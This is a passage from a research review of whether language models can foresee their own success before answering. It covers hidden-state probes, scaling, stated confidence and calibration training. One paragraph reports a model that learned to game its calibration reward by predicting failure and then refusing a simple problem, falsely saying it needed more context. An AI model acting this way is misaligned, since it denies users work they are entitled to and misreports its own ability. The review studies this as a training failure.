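The state after the answer was the better predictor in every case, as expected. But between the smallest and largest models, the AUROC for the state before the answer rose about twice as much, by 0.11 to 0.14 compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the state after it. On BBH, the gap between the two fell from 0.120 to 0.051. So in the larger models, more of what can be predicted about the outcome can be predicted before the model writes anything.

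Before fitting the probes, Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights at each model size so that the hidden states would predict success. This has the same problem as the 2022 study, in which the predictor grew along with the model.

They report results from frozen states only for the four-billion-parameter model. When it answered without its extended reasoning mode, predictions made before the answer had an AUROC of 0.594 on MedQA, 0.611 on MedMCQA and 0.735 on BBH. Fine-tuning added 0.03 to 0.05, so most of the signal was already in the frozen states. However, a classifier given only the question's text scored 0.540, 0.573 and 0.714, which is only 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the frozen states.

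The fine-tuned results also vary from run to run. The researchers fine-tuned the 4B model twice, for two versions of the system, and its AUROC on MedQA before answering was 0.639 in one and 0.679 in the other. The two procedures differed slightly, but the gap is larger than the drop from 4B to 9B in the table. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of neighboring sizes means little. The overall rise from 2B to 27B is too large and consistent across the three tasks to dismiss as variation between runs.

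### Threshold and plateau, or steady growth

For simple facts, the evidence from frozen models fits a threshold followed by a plateau better than steady improvement with size. In the Pythia family, where training data doesn't change with size, most of the improvement comes between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Above that, differences between families are at least as large as differences between sizes. The main evidence of further improvement is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which leads clearly on only one dataset.

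Kadavath and colleagues and Alkiek and colleagues found growth well beyond that range, but both groups fine-tuned their models, so some of the growth may come from the predictor improving with size. A linear probe on a larger model only gets a somewhat longer input vector. The tasks also differ, and prediction may keep improving with size on medical exams and reasoning puzzles after it has stopped improving on simple facts. Separating these explanations would require testing linear probes on frozen models and fine-tuned predictors on the same questions, at every size of one model family.

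## Probes on mathematics and code

By the end of a trivia question, the model's hidden state may already favor the first word of the answer, and a probe only has to detect that. On a competition mathematics problem, the model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. There is usually no answer to detect at the end of the prompt, so the probe has to predict whether the model will solve the problem.

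Whether a model solves a math or coding problem depends partly on mistakes it might make after the prediction. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. Its success rate is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. At 95% per step, the rate falls to 0.36. No predictor can identify in advance which attempts will fail, so a good forecast depends on how many steps the problem needs and how reliable the model is at steps of that kind. A hidden state could contain information about both before the model starts solving the problem.

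### Reading the state before the first step

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict to some extent whether a model would solve a mathematics problem before it began its answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve problems from three datasets, then selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that guessing would score 50%. A small neural network that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted the outcome with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. A classifier that used BERT, an older language model, and saw only the text was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate across all six combinations of model and dataset.

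Seeing more of the solution did not always make the probe more accurate. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. But Afzal and colleagues limited every solution to 512 tokens, and the Olympiad solutions averaged about 400, so some probably failed because they were cut off before they finished. A probe could predict some of these failures just by estimating how long a solution the problem needs.

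*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes on a wider range of models and tasks. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, two of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small general Qwen model, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. The math problems came from GSM8K, from MATH (a set of competition problems), and from two American school contests, the AMC and the harder AIME. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, which counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests.

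A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. The researchers trained a probe for every layer at each of these positions and kept the one that did best on validation questions. They used several labels, including the success rate over repeated samples (5 for GPT-OSS-20B, 50 for most other models), whether the greedy answer was correct, and whether the most common of five answers was correct. For code, the label was whether any of five programs passed.

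For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe predicted whether the most common answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.845 on MATH and 0.784 on GSM8K. A classifier that used only the frequencies of the words in the question scored 0.761 and 0.568. So linear probes can work on GSM8K, even though the trivia-trained probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues were near chance there. A probe trained on MATH still scored 0.720 on GSM8K. The models in the two studies differ, but the trivia-trained probes probably failed more because they were moved from trivia to mathematics than because the signal was missing.

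### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on the results of students who took the contest. This let Lugoloobi and colleagues train probes to predict both how hard a problem is for people and how often the model solves it. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

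Part of this gap comes from the targets themselves. The human ratings are spread over a continuous scale, while a model's success rates bunch together when it solves most of the problems. Suppose a model always fails a fraction f of the problems and always solves the rest. A predictor that gives every problem a different score can't reproduce the ties, so even if it ranks every solved problem above every failed one, its rank correlation can't exceed

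√(3f(1 − f)).

On the AMC problems, GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was wrong 39.7% of the time at low effort and 16.3% at high effort. These values of f give limits on the correlation of 0.85 and 0.64. The measured correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Real success rates can also fall between 0 and 1, so the true limits are probably somewhat higher, but bunching could account for much of the drop.

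Difficulty for the model is still distinct from difficulty for people. At every effort level, the probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did. As effort increased, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model also wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, including ones it usually solved.

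This suggests that the hidden states contain information about what is hard for this particular model. It doesn't establish privileged access, which is information about a model's own success that an outside observer of the same question lacks. Direct comparisons have not found such access in mathematics.

### What changed when the model reasoned for longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They conclude that success becomes harder to read from the hidden states as the model reasons more. But the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, and the AUROC figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The results for each test look quite different. Each cell gives the figure at low effort and then at high effort:

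| Test | Questions | Model accuracy | Linear probe AUROC | Non-linear probe AUROC | Word-frequency AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.831 → 0.823 | 0.771 → 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.763 → 0.610 | 0.670 → 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.769 → 0.858 | 0.602 → 0.339 |
| Average of the three | – | – | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
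| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | – | 0.692 → 0.625 |

(The published AMC figures for the non-linear probe are identical to those for the linear one at every effort level, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

The linear probe did not get worse on MATH. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two of the 30 problems wrong at high effort. The AUROC there compares those two failures with the 28 successes, so it is based on only 56 pairs. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

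The AMC result is better evidence that prediction became harder. With almost 3,000 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so a fall of 0.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that failures became rarer and the ones that remain are harder to recognise. Rarity alone wouldn't change AUROC. But at low effort, the model fails many problems that are plainly too hard to solve with so little reasoning. If more reasoning solves most of those, the remaining failures may look much like the successes.

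The probe also has fewer failures to learn from at high effort. It had 640 AMC problems for training, which would include about 250 failures at low effort and 100 at high effort if they resembled the test problems. On MATH, where the AUROC did not fall much, a similar estimate gives about 480 failures even at high effort. Retraining the low-effort probe with only 100 failures would test this explanation. Errors in the reference answers also matter more when the model rarely fails. If 1% of GSM8K's reference answers were wrong, they could account for almost a fifth of the high-effort failures.

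Longer reasoning may also make a model's answers depend more on chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and an inconsistent part, where its answers vary between attempts. Among attempts at the same question, the inconsistent share was higher in the longer ones. But giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced this share, and raising the effort setting of GPT-OSS-20B is more like giving it a larger budget, so the paper only partly supports this explanation.

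Another result suggests that chance variation between attempts need not greatly limit prediction, even for a reasoning model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, analysed 256 attempts by a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 MATH problems. The success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an AUROC of 0.981. A question-only predictor that knew each problem's true success rate would do about as well. GPT-OSS-20B's results may vary more between attempts at the same AMC problem, but five attempts per problem are too few to measure this precisely.

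Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the information is still there but a linear probe can no longer extract it. This explanation has little support. They point out that a non-linear probe averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear one, but that advantage comes entirely from the two failed AIME problems. The non-linear probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K, and much worse at predicting the success rate on AMC at high effort, with a rank correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40.

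The word-frequency classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.58, again mostly because of AIME, but it also fell on AMC, from 0.692 to 0.625. This classifier never uses the hidden states, so a change in the model's internal representation can't explain the drop. The most likely explanation for most of the AMC result is that the remaining failures depended less on recognisable features of the question, and that both predictors had fewer failures to learn from.

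At both effort levels, the probe read the hidden state before the model had written anything. Bulut's alternative explanation therefore can't account for this fall. It suggests that a probe picks up information about the problem that fades from the hidden states as the model writes.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to route each question to whichever of five model settings had the best predicted success after a penalty for cost. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of using high effort for every question (92.1% against 92.0%) for $12.56 instead of $40. But using medium effort for every question gave 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving did not require a probe.

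### Whether larger models are easier to predict

The same study provides little evidence that prediction improves with model size. For greedy answers, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7B version. The difference comes from AIME, where the smaller model solved two of the 30 problems and the larger one solved three. On MATH the scores were 0.837 and 0.827, and on GSM8K they were 0.762 and 0.778. When the task was to predict whether the most common of five answers was correct, the larger model had the higher average (0.80 against 0.76). On AMC, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.64 for both models.

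There is better evidence that larger models more clearly represent how difficult humans find a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty ratings of AMC problems rose from about 0.82 in small models to 0.89 in large ones. For GSM8K problems, which were rated by how well other language models had done on them, the best correlation was only 0.58, and the correlation barely improved with size. On their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation for AMC and 5% for GSM8K.

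When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, the probe for human difficulty improved and the probe for other models' difficulty got worse. The two sets of problems are very different, so the source of the ratings may not explain the whole contrast. Neither rating measures the probed model's own success rate, so a probe could get better at predicting human difficulty as models grow without getting better at predicting those models' own failures.

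Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) report in *What Am I Missing?* that prediction improved with size in Qwen3. The model pauses partway through a solution and asks a "teacher" model a question about its work. Before the teacher replies, a small non-linear network uses the hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often the model will end up with the correct answer. The Brier score fell from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter one. This isn't strictly P(IK), because the model has already started its solution.

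Greater accuracy alone could produce an improvement of that size. On 485 MATH problems, without extended reasoning, the smaller model was right 76.5% of the time and the larger one 88.5%. If we graded one answer per problem and the models were right at those rates, a predictor that always output the model's average accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.180 for the smaller model and 0.102 for the larger. Its score would improve by more than the real probe's did, even though it uses no information about individual problems.

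An appendix to the paper also gives Brier scores of 0.197, 0.209 and 0.195 for the models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, which show no clear trend. In validation, the probe explained 80% of the variation in outcomes for the two smaller models but 55% for the largest. But the rank correlation with correctness rose from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.33 for the largest, so the ranking may have improved a little.

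### Code

Code suits this research because tests can grade programs without comparing the wording of answers. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model's first program passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which programs would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881.

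Longer problem descriptions tend to go with harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal doesn't depend on a linear effect of length.

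The probe may still depend on other features of the question. LiveCodeBench includes easy, medium and hard tasks, and Di Cicco did not test how well those labels alone would predict success. Each program also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the probe could have recognised some tasks that needed a longer program.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-frequency results show why a stronger baseline than question length matters. On LiveCodeBench, their linear probes scored 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for the 7B version, while word frequencies alone scored 0.86 and 0.84. For the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). These models and labels differ from Di Cicco's, but a classifier given only a question's words can clearly do much better than one given only its length.

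### After the reasoning has started

A probe that reads the hidden states after the model has started reasoning could detect signs of how a particular attempt is going. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a short list of facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the main test used only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote.

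Much of this could reflect the difficulty of the question. On another 1,164 questions, the hidden states scored 0.683, and token probabilities combined with simple features of the question, such as the number of proof steps, scored 0.681. Kirin also found that the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty, which is the more relevant result for P(IK).

To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The effect appeared mostly in pairs where the wrong attempt would commit to its answer first, so the probe may have been detecting that the model was about to rush. A simple classifier given the same text did about as well. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 53% of pairs, which is too close to chance to show an effect.

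Bulut explains why comparisons within a problem are needed. Some of the pairs of successes and failures behind an AUROC may come from the same problem. If λ is the share that do, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

When a study uses one attempt per problem, λ is zero. A high AUROC then shows only that the probe distinguishes between problems, even if the probe reads the model's state midway through an attempt. P(IK) gives every attempt at a question the same score, so its AUROC within a problem is always 0.5.

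Bulut used the 256 attempts per problem to train a probe on the model's state after four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496, near chance, among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better from about 32 tokens onward, reaching 0.556 at best. Most of the information that distinguished these attempts came from three problems with few failures, and in two of them the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. As in Kirin's logic task, the clearest early sign of failure was that the attempt would end too soon.

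## What models say when asked in advance

The simplest way to get an advance estimate is to show the model a question and ask for the percentage chance that it knows the answer. This requires no training or access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models available only through a company's servers. Stated confidence performed poorly compared with the trivia-trained probes, but those tests covered only open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

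### Predicting success on programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their own success on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The researchers showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. They then gave the model the same task separately and tested the program it wrote.

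Despite the warning, every model was overconfident, with an average prediction higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most models still did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks of general ability. Neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with ability among the Llama and GPT models. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in ability and AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

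This result is only loosely about size, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for these models, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as scale. Overconfidence can also fall through greater ability alone. For example, a model that gives itself a 90% chance of success on every task but solves only 40% of them is overconfident by 50 percentage points. If its successor also answers "90%" every time but solves 60%, the gap shrinks to 30 points. The successor is no better at predicting which tasks it will solve, so its AUROC stays at 0.5. The apparent rise in the Claude models' AUROC is therefore more interesting than the fall in overconfidence.

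Several of the models can reason at length in text that the user does not see. A model could write the whole program in this hidden reasoning and then base its percentage on that program. The percentage would then be an estimate of P(True), even though the user saw it before any answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for this experiment, so the results describe these models in a weaker mode than people would normally choose for a hard problem.

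The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, rescaling alone removed much of the error in Kimi K2.6's advance estimates for emergency patients, which is some evidence that newer models' estimates still need correcting. But those estimates came from the probabilities the model assigned to two letters, so they don't show how accurate it would be if it stated a percentage.

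### Contracts and software repairs

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a working program, lost $1 for a faulty one, and could see its earlier results. It could not solve half of the tasks. All the models remained overconfident, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they declined more offers. They had become only slightly better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures at the end than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

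The models' contract decisions closely followed their stated percentages, with offers accepted above some threshold and declined below it. Barkan and colleagues take this as support for treating the percentages as honest reports of confidence. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model wrote the percentage and the decision in the same line, and it would be odd to write "85%" and then decline the offer.

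The contracts also can't show whether a model knows its own limits or just recognises hard tasks. They came from 271 tasks that every model in the original line-up had solved and 193 that every one had failed, so a model can do well by judging general difficulty alone.

### Model size and stated confidence

A cleaner comparison of sizes comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, who used three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to write a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence and then answer the question. The researchers measured this before and after training the models to give better estimates. They trained only on mathematics problems, so the tests on programming (MBPP and HumanEval) and facts (SimpleQA and TriviaQA) are out of distribution. The table gives the AUROC:

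| Test | 1.5B, untrained | 3B, untrained | 7B, untrained | 1.5B, trained | 3B, trained | 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MBPP | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| HumanEval | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
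| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

(The table leaves out two sets of 30 competition problems, because these models solved at most four problems in either set.)

Without training, the smallest model's estimates of whether it would know an answer were close to useless. The largest model did better on five of the six tests, but its best AUROC was only 0.67. After training, size made little difference. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked questions better than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on every test, and about as well as the trained 7-billion-parameter model on most.

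So the smallest model could get enough information from a question to predict fairly well whether it would answer correctly, but without training it did not turn that information into a useful number. Larger untrained models may have done better because they were better at this conversion. The results don't show what the trained models based their predictions on, though it could have been the difficulty of the question.

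The untrained models' calibration also improved with size, mainly because their accuracy rose rather than because their confidence fell. When a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the average confidence. For the three sizes and the averages over mathematics, programming and factual questions, that sum is between 0.87 and 0.99. On factual questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.72 and got 15% right, while the 7-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.58 and got 30% right, so both must have stated about 87% confidence on average.

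Training a model to be more accurate doesn't fix this either. Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers only. Its calibration error on factual questions stayed at 0.58, and its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

### Two size results that are not quite P(IK)

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* that the ability to recall everything learned about a person does appear with size. They fine-tuned models with between 7 million and 3 billion parameters on the diaries of invented people. Each person had between one and eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The models also saw example requests to recall all of someone's entries in order. They were then tested on people whose entries they had seen, but for whom they had seen no example request. An answer counted only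 if it reproduced every entry exactly.

Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes stopping too soon and sometimes inventing extra ones. Larger models recalled the right number if the training set was large enough. The size at which this happened depended on the type of model. On the largest datasets, an OPT model with 125 million parameters did far better than a Pythia model with 160 million. Flan-T5 models improved only at 783 million parameters or more, and only on the two largest datasets.

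Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know, but the models never had to state a number or a probability before starting. A model could pass this test without knowing the total in advance, by recalling one entry after another and stopping when nothing else came up, as a person can list their cousins without first knowing how many they have.

Separate tests show that much of the difficulty lay in gathering scattered material. When the researchers put all of a person's entries in a single training document, every model did much better, and the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect. Even small models can therefore recall a long text and stop at the end, but finding the end of a collection they had seen only in pieces took more scale.

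Hu's comparison of Qwen2.5 models used signals to judge answers that the models had already given, so it doesn't test P(IK) either. The AUROC levelled off near 0.8, but that level depended on the questions. The 72-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of only 0.67 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The signals included how strongly the model's probabilities favored one option, as well as its stated confidence. For a one-letter answer, those probabilities exist just before the model writes the letter, so a system could use them in advance. But because not all the signals were stated in words, the plateau near 0.8 can't be taken as a limit on what models can put into words before answering.

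### What an early estimate should learn from

Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning to train a model to state P(IK) as a number, an idea that Kadavath and colleagues dropped in 2022. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The same responses also give the model's success rate on each question, so there is no need to generate more to measure it.

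Finlay and colleagues train a model to state two probabilities in each response, one before it starts reasoning and one after its answer. They argue the two need different targets because the model has different information at each point. The first should match the success rate over all attempts at the question, and the second should match the result of that one attempt.

Training the early estimate on single results would not bias it, because single results average out to the success rate, as the yes-or-no labels of 2022 did. But they are much noisier than a rate measured over 32 attempts.

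Training on the wrong target does more harm to the estimate made after the answer. In one problem from Finlay and colleagues, 196 people have the flu after two rounds of infection, and the model has to find how many people each person infects per round. The model set up the wrong equation, found that it had no whole-number solution, and guessed 14 (the answer is 13). Its stated confidence dropped from 0.80 to 0.30. Training on the overall success rate would not have taught the model to lower its estimate after running into trouble, because every attempt at the problem would have had the same target. More data would not have helped, since the overall success rate is the wrong target for any particular attempt.

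To test this, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On questions unlike those in training, the swap gave both of their models higher calibration error. On TriviaQA, the error rose from 0.082 to 0.128 for the smaller model and from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger one. On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap. All these figures are for the estimate made after the answer. They support using single results as the target for that estimate, but they don't show how much the earlier estimate gains from using the success rate.

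### Training a model to state its confidence first

Li and colleagues train only the early estimate. The reward for the confidence is −(s − p)², where s is the confidence the model wrote and p is the share of its attempts that succeed. The model gets a separate reward for a correct answer. The target p comes from the model's current attempts, so it changes as the model improves, whereas the 2022 labels described a fixed model.

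Calibration improved a lot, even on new kinds of question. For the 3-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but it hardly changed on programming (0.30 to 0.28). The results don't depend on training with mathematics. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on programming instead, its AUROC was 0.76 on both mathematics and factual questions.

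They compared the method with two other predictors, a small network that read the model's hidden states and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw only the question. Both learned from results on the same mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these predictors did nearly as well as stated confidence on MATH-500, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.78 compared with 0.84. The gap was larger on TriviaQA, at 0.60 and 0.62 compared with 0.72. Stated confidence seems to have carried over better to new subjects, although the targets were not identical, because the other two predictors were tested on a version of the model trained only for accuracy.

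The design of the rewards mattered a great deal. In one test, Li and colleagues trained the model for accuracy first and then rewarded it only for stating its confidence accurately. The model learned that it could make its predictions almost perfect by predicting failure and then refusing to answer. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and then wrote that it needed more context, although the problem is simple and complete (x is −2).

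Rewarding correct answers at the same time prevents this. Li and colleagues also apply each reward only to the part of the response it concerns, so the confidence reward changes how the model states its confidence but not how it solves the problem. When they applied both rewards to the whole response, AUROC stayed about the same on mathematics but fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on programming.

This kind of training can make a model less accurate. Compared with a model trained only for accuracy, the 7-billion-parameter model lost two to three percentage points on mathematics and factual questions and none on programming. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost ten points on programming. Other results are mixed. Ni and colleagues tested two methods that train a model to state its confidence after answering, which lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5 and 10 points. Finlay and colleagues' own method lowered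 accuracy by less than two points.

### An early estimate that hardly changes

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Both models did well on new problems of the same kind, with calibration errors of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger, and AUROCs of 0.806 and 0.797. But these results, like those of the swap, are for estimates made after the answer.

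For the early estimate, they give only the average for responses that turned out right and for those that turned out wrong. A useful predictor should give clearly higher numbers to the first group:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Before reasoning, right / wrong | After answering, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.785 / 0.626 | 0.835 / 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.641 / 0.514 | 0.813 / 0.540 |
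| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.466 / 0.408 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.429 / 0.372 | 0.468 / 0.339 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.936 / 0.912 | 0.868 / 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.899 / 0.885 | 0.797 / 0.525 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.890 / 0.888 | 0.648 / 0.504 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.878 / 0.876 | 0.534 / 0.443 |

The smaller model's early estimates are somewhat informative. They separate right from wrong answers on mathematics and TriviaQA, and their average falls on harder tests, though it stays much too high on SimpleQA. Some individual estimates are poor. For example, the model gave itself a 20% chance of naming Della Street's employer, then easily recalled that he was Perry Mason. It also guessed wrong about when a small Colombian municipality was founded, after giving itself an 80% chance of knowing.

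The larger model's early estimate is close to 0.9 whatever the question. It averages 0.93 on mathematics, where the model is right 82% of the time, and 0.88 on SimpleQA, where it is right 5% of the time. We can't calculate an AUROC from averages, but estimates this similar are of little use as probabilities when accuracy differs so much.

The difference between these two models is not good evidence that early estimates get worse with size, because the models have different designs and their training also differed in a way that probably matters. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded everything at once from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values. The training method relies on differences in reward between responses to the same question. Those responses all have the same target for the early estimate, so if the model writes nearly the same number each time, the rewards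 barely differ and the model learns little from them. Correctness varies much more between responses, so the reward for it dominates.

To address this, they added a first stage in which only the early estimate counted. This stage lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model but only 100 for the larger one. The larger model spent the remaining 400 steps in the mixed stage, where the signal for the early estimate is weak. A longer first stage might have produced a better estimate, but they don't report trying one.

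They also tested a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method that did not treat the two parts of the response separately. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.681 for the smaller model and 0.508 for the larger. The larger model's calibration error was still only 0.023, because it gave nearly every problem the same estimate, which was close to its overall accuracy. Together with the drop to 0.52 that Li and colleagues saw on programming without separate rewards, this suggests that training a model to state P(IK) can work but fails easily.

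### The gap between before and after

For the smaller model from Finlay and colleagues, average estimates for right and wrong responses to the mathematics problems differed by 0.16 before reasoning and 0.29 afterwards. On TriviaQA, the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.27. The comparison is fairly direct because the same model made both estimates in the same responses.

The network that Ni and colleagues trained on hidden states also did worse before the model answered than after, with an AUROC about 0.10 lower on mathematics and 0.08 lower on factual questions. The pre-answer version was trained to predict the model's success rate over eight attempts, the target Finlay and colleagues recommend.

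On mathematics, the subject of the training, the calibration error was 0.124 before the answer and 0.103 after it, so the early estimate was worse at ranking but only slightly less well calibrated. As the earlier example with easy and hard questions showed, even a perfect early estimate can be well calibrated and still rank single answers imperfectly. On questions of fact, the early estimate's calibration error was more than twice that of the late one. Waiting for the answer isn't the only possible remedy, because an estimate can be well calibrated without it. The early network had learned how often the model solved mathematics problems, and those probabilities did not carry over to questions of fact.

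Differences in training may explain part of the gap. For the late version, the target was 0 for every wrong answer and the question's success rate for every right one. Ni and colleagues also had to approximate the early hidden states, because they had saved copies of the model at only three points during its training. The states therefore came from slightly different versions of the model than the ones that had produced the answers.

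Qwen3-8B was also asked to state its confidence together with its answer. With no training for this, its AUROC was 0.723 on mathematics and 0.612 on questions of fact. The network that read the hidden states before the answer did better, scoring 0.785 and 0.650. The network had the advantage of learning from graded attempts, and the two methods were tested on different sets of responses. Even so, this fits the results for the small Qwen2.5 models, where training brought out much more information than the untrained models' numbers contained.

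### What rescaling can and can't repair

If a model's stated confidence is too high by a predictable amount, one can correct it without retraining the model. A curve fitted to some graded answers maps stated confidence to observed accuracy, and one can then apply it to every new estimate.

The error can be large. Ni and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works. Its stated confidence averaged 0.946, but it got only 22.4% of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.723. A fitted curve could lower the average confidence to 0.22 and remove most of this error, much as rescaling did for the advance estimates that Yang and colleagues collected on SimpleQA.

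But rescaling can't improve the ranking, so the AUROC on PopQA would stay at 0.569. A system that searched for help on the lowest-scoring half of the questions would choose nearly the same questions before and after rescaling, and its choice would be only a little better than random.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Subtracting 0.72 from every estimate would fix the average on PopQA. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the same model's average stated confidence was 0.978, and it got 53.7% right. The same subtraction there would lower its average confidence to 0.26, about half its actual accuracy.

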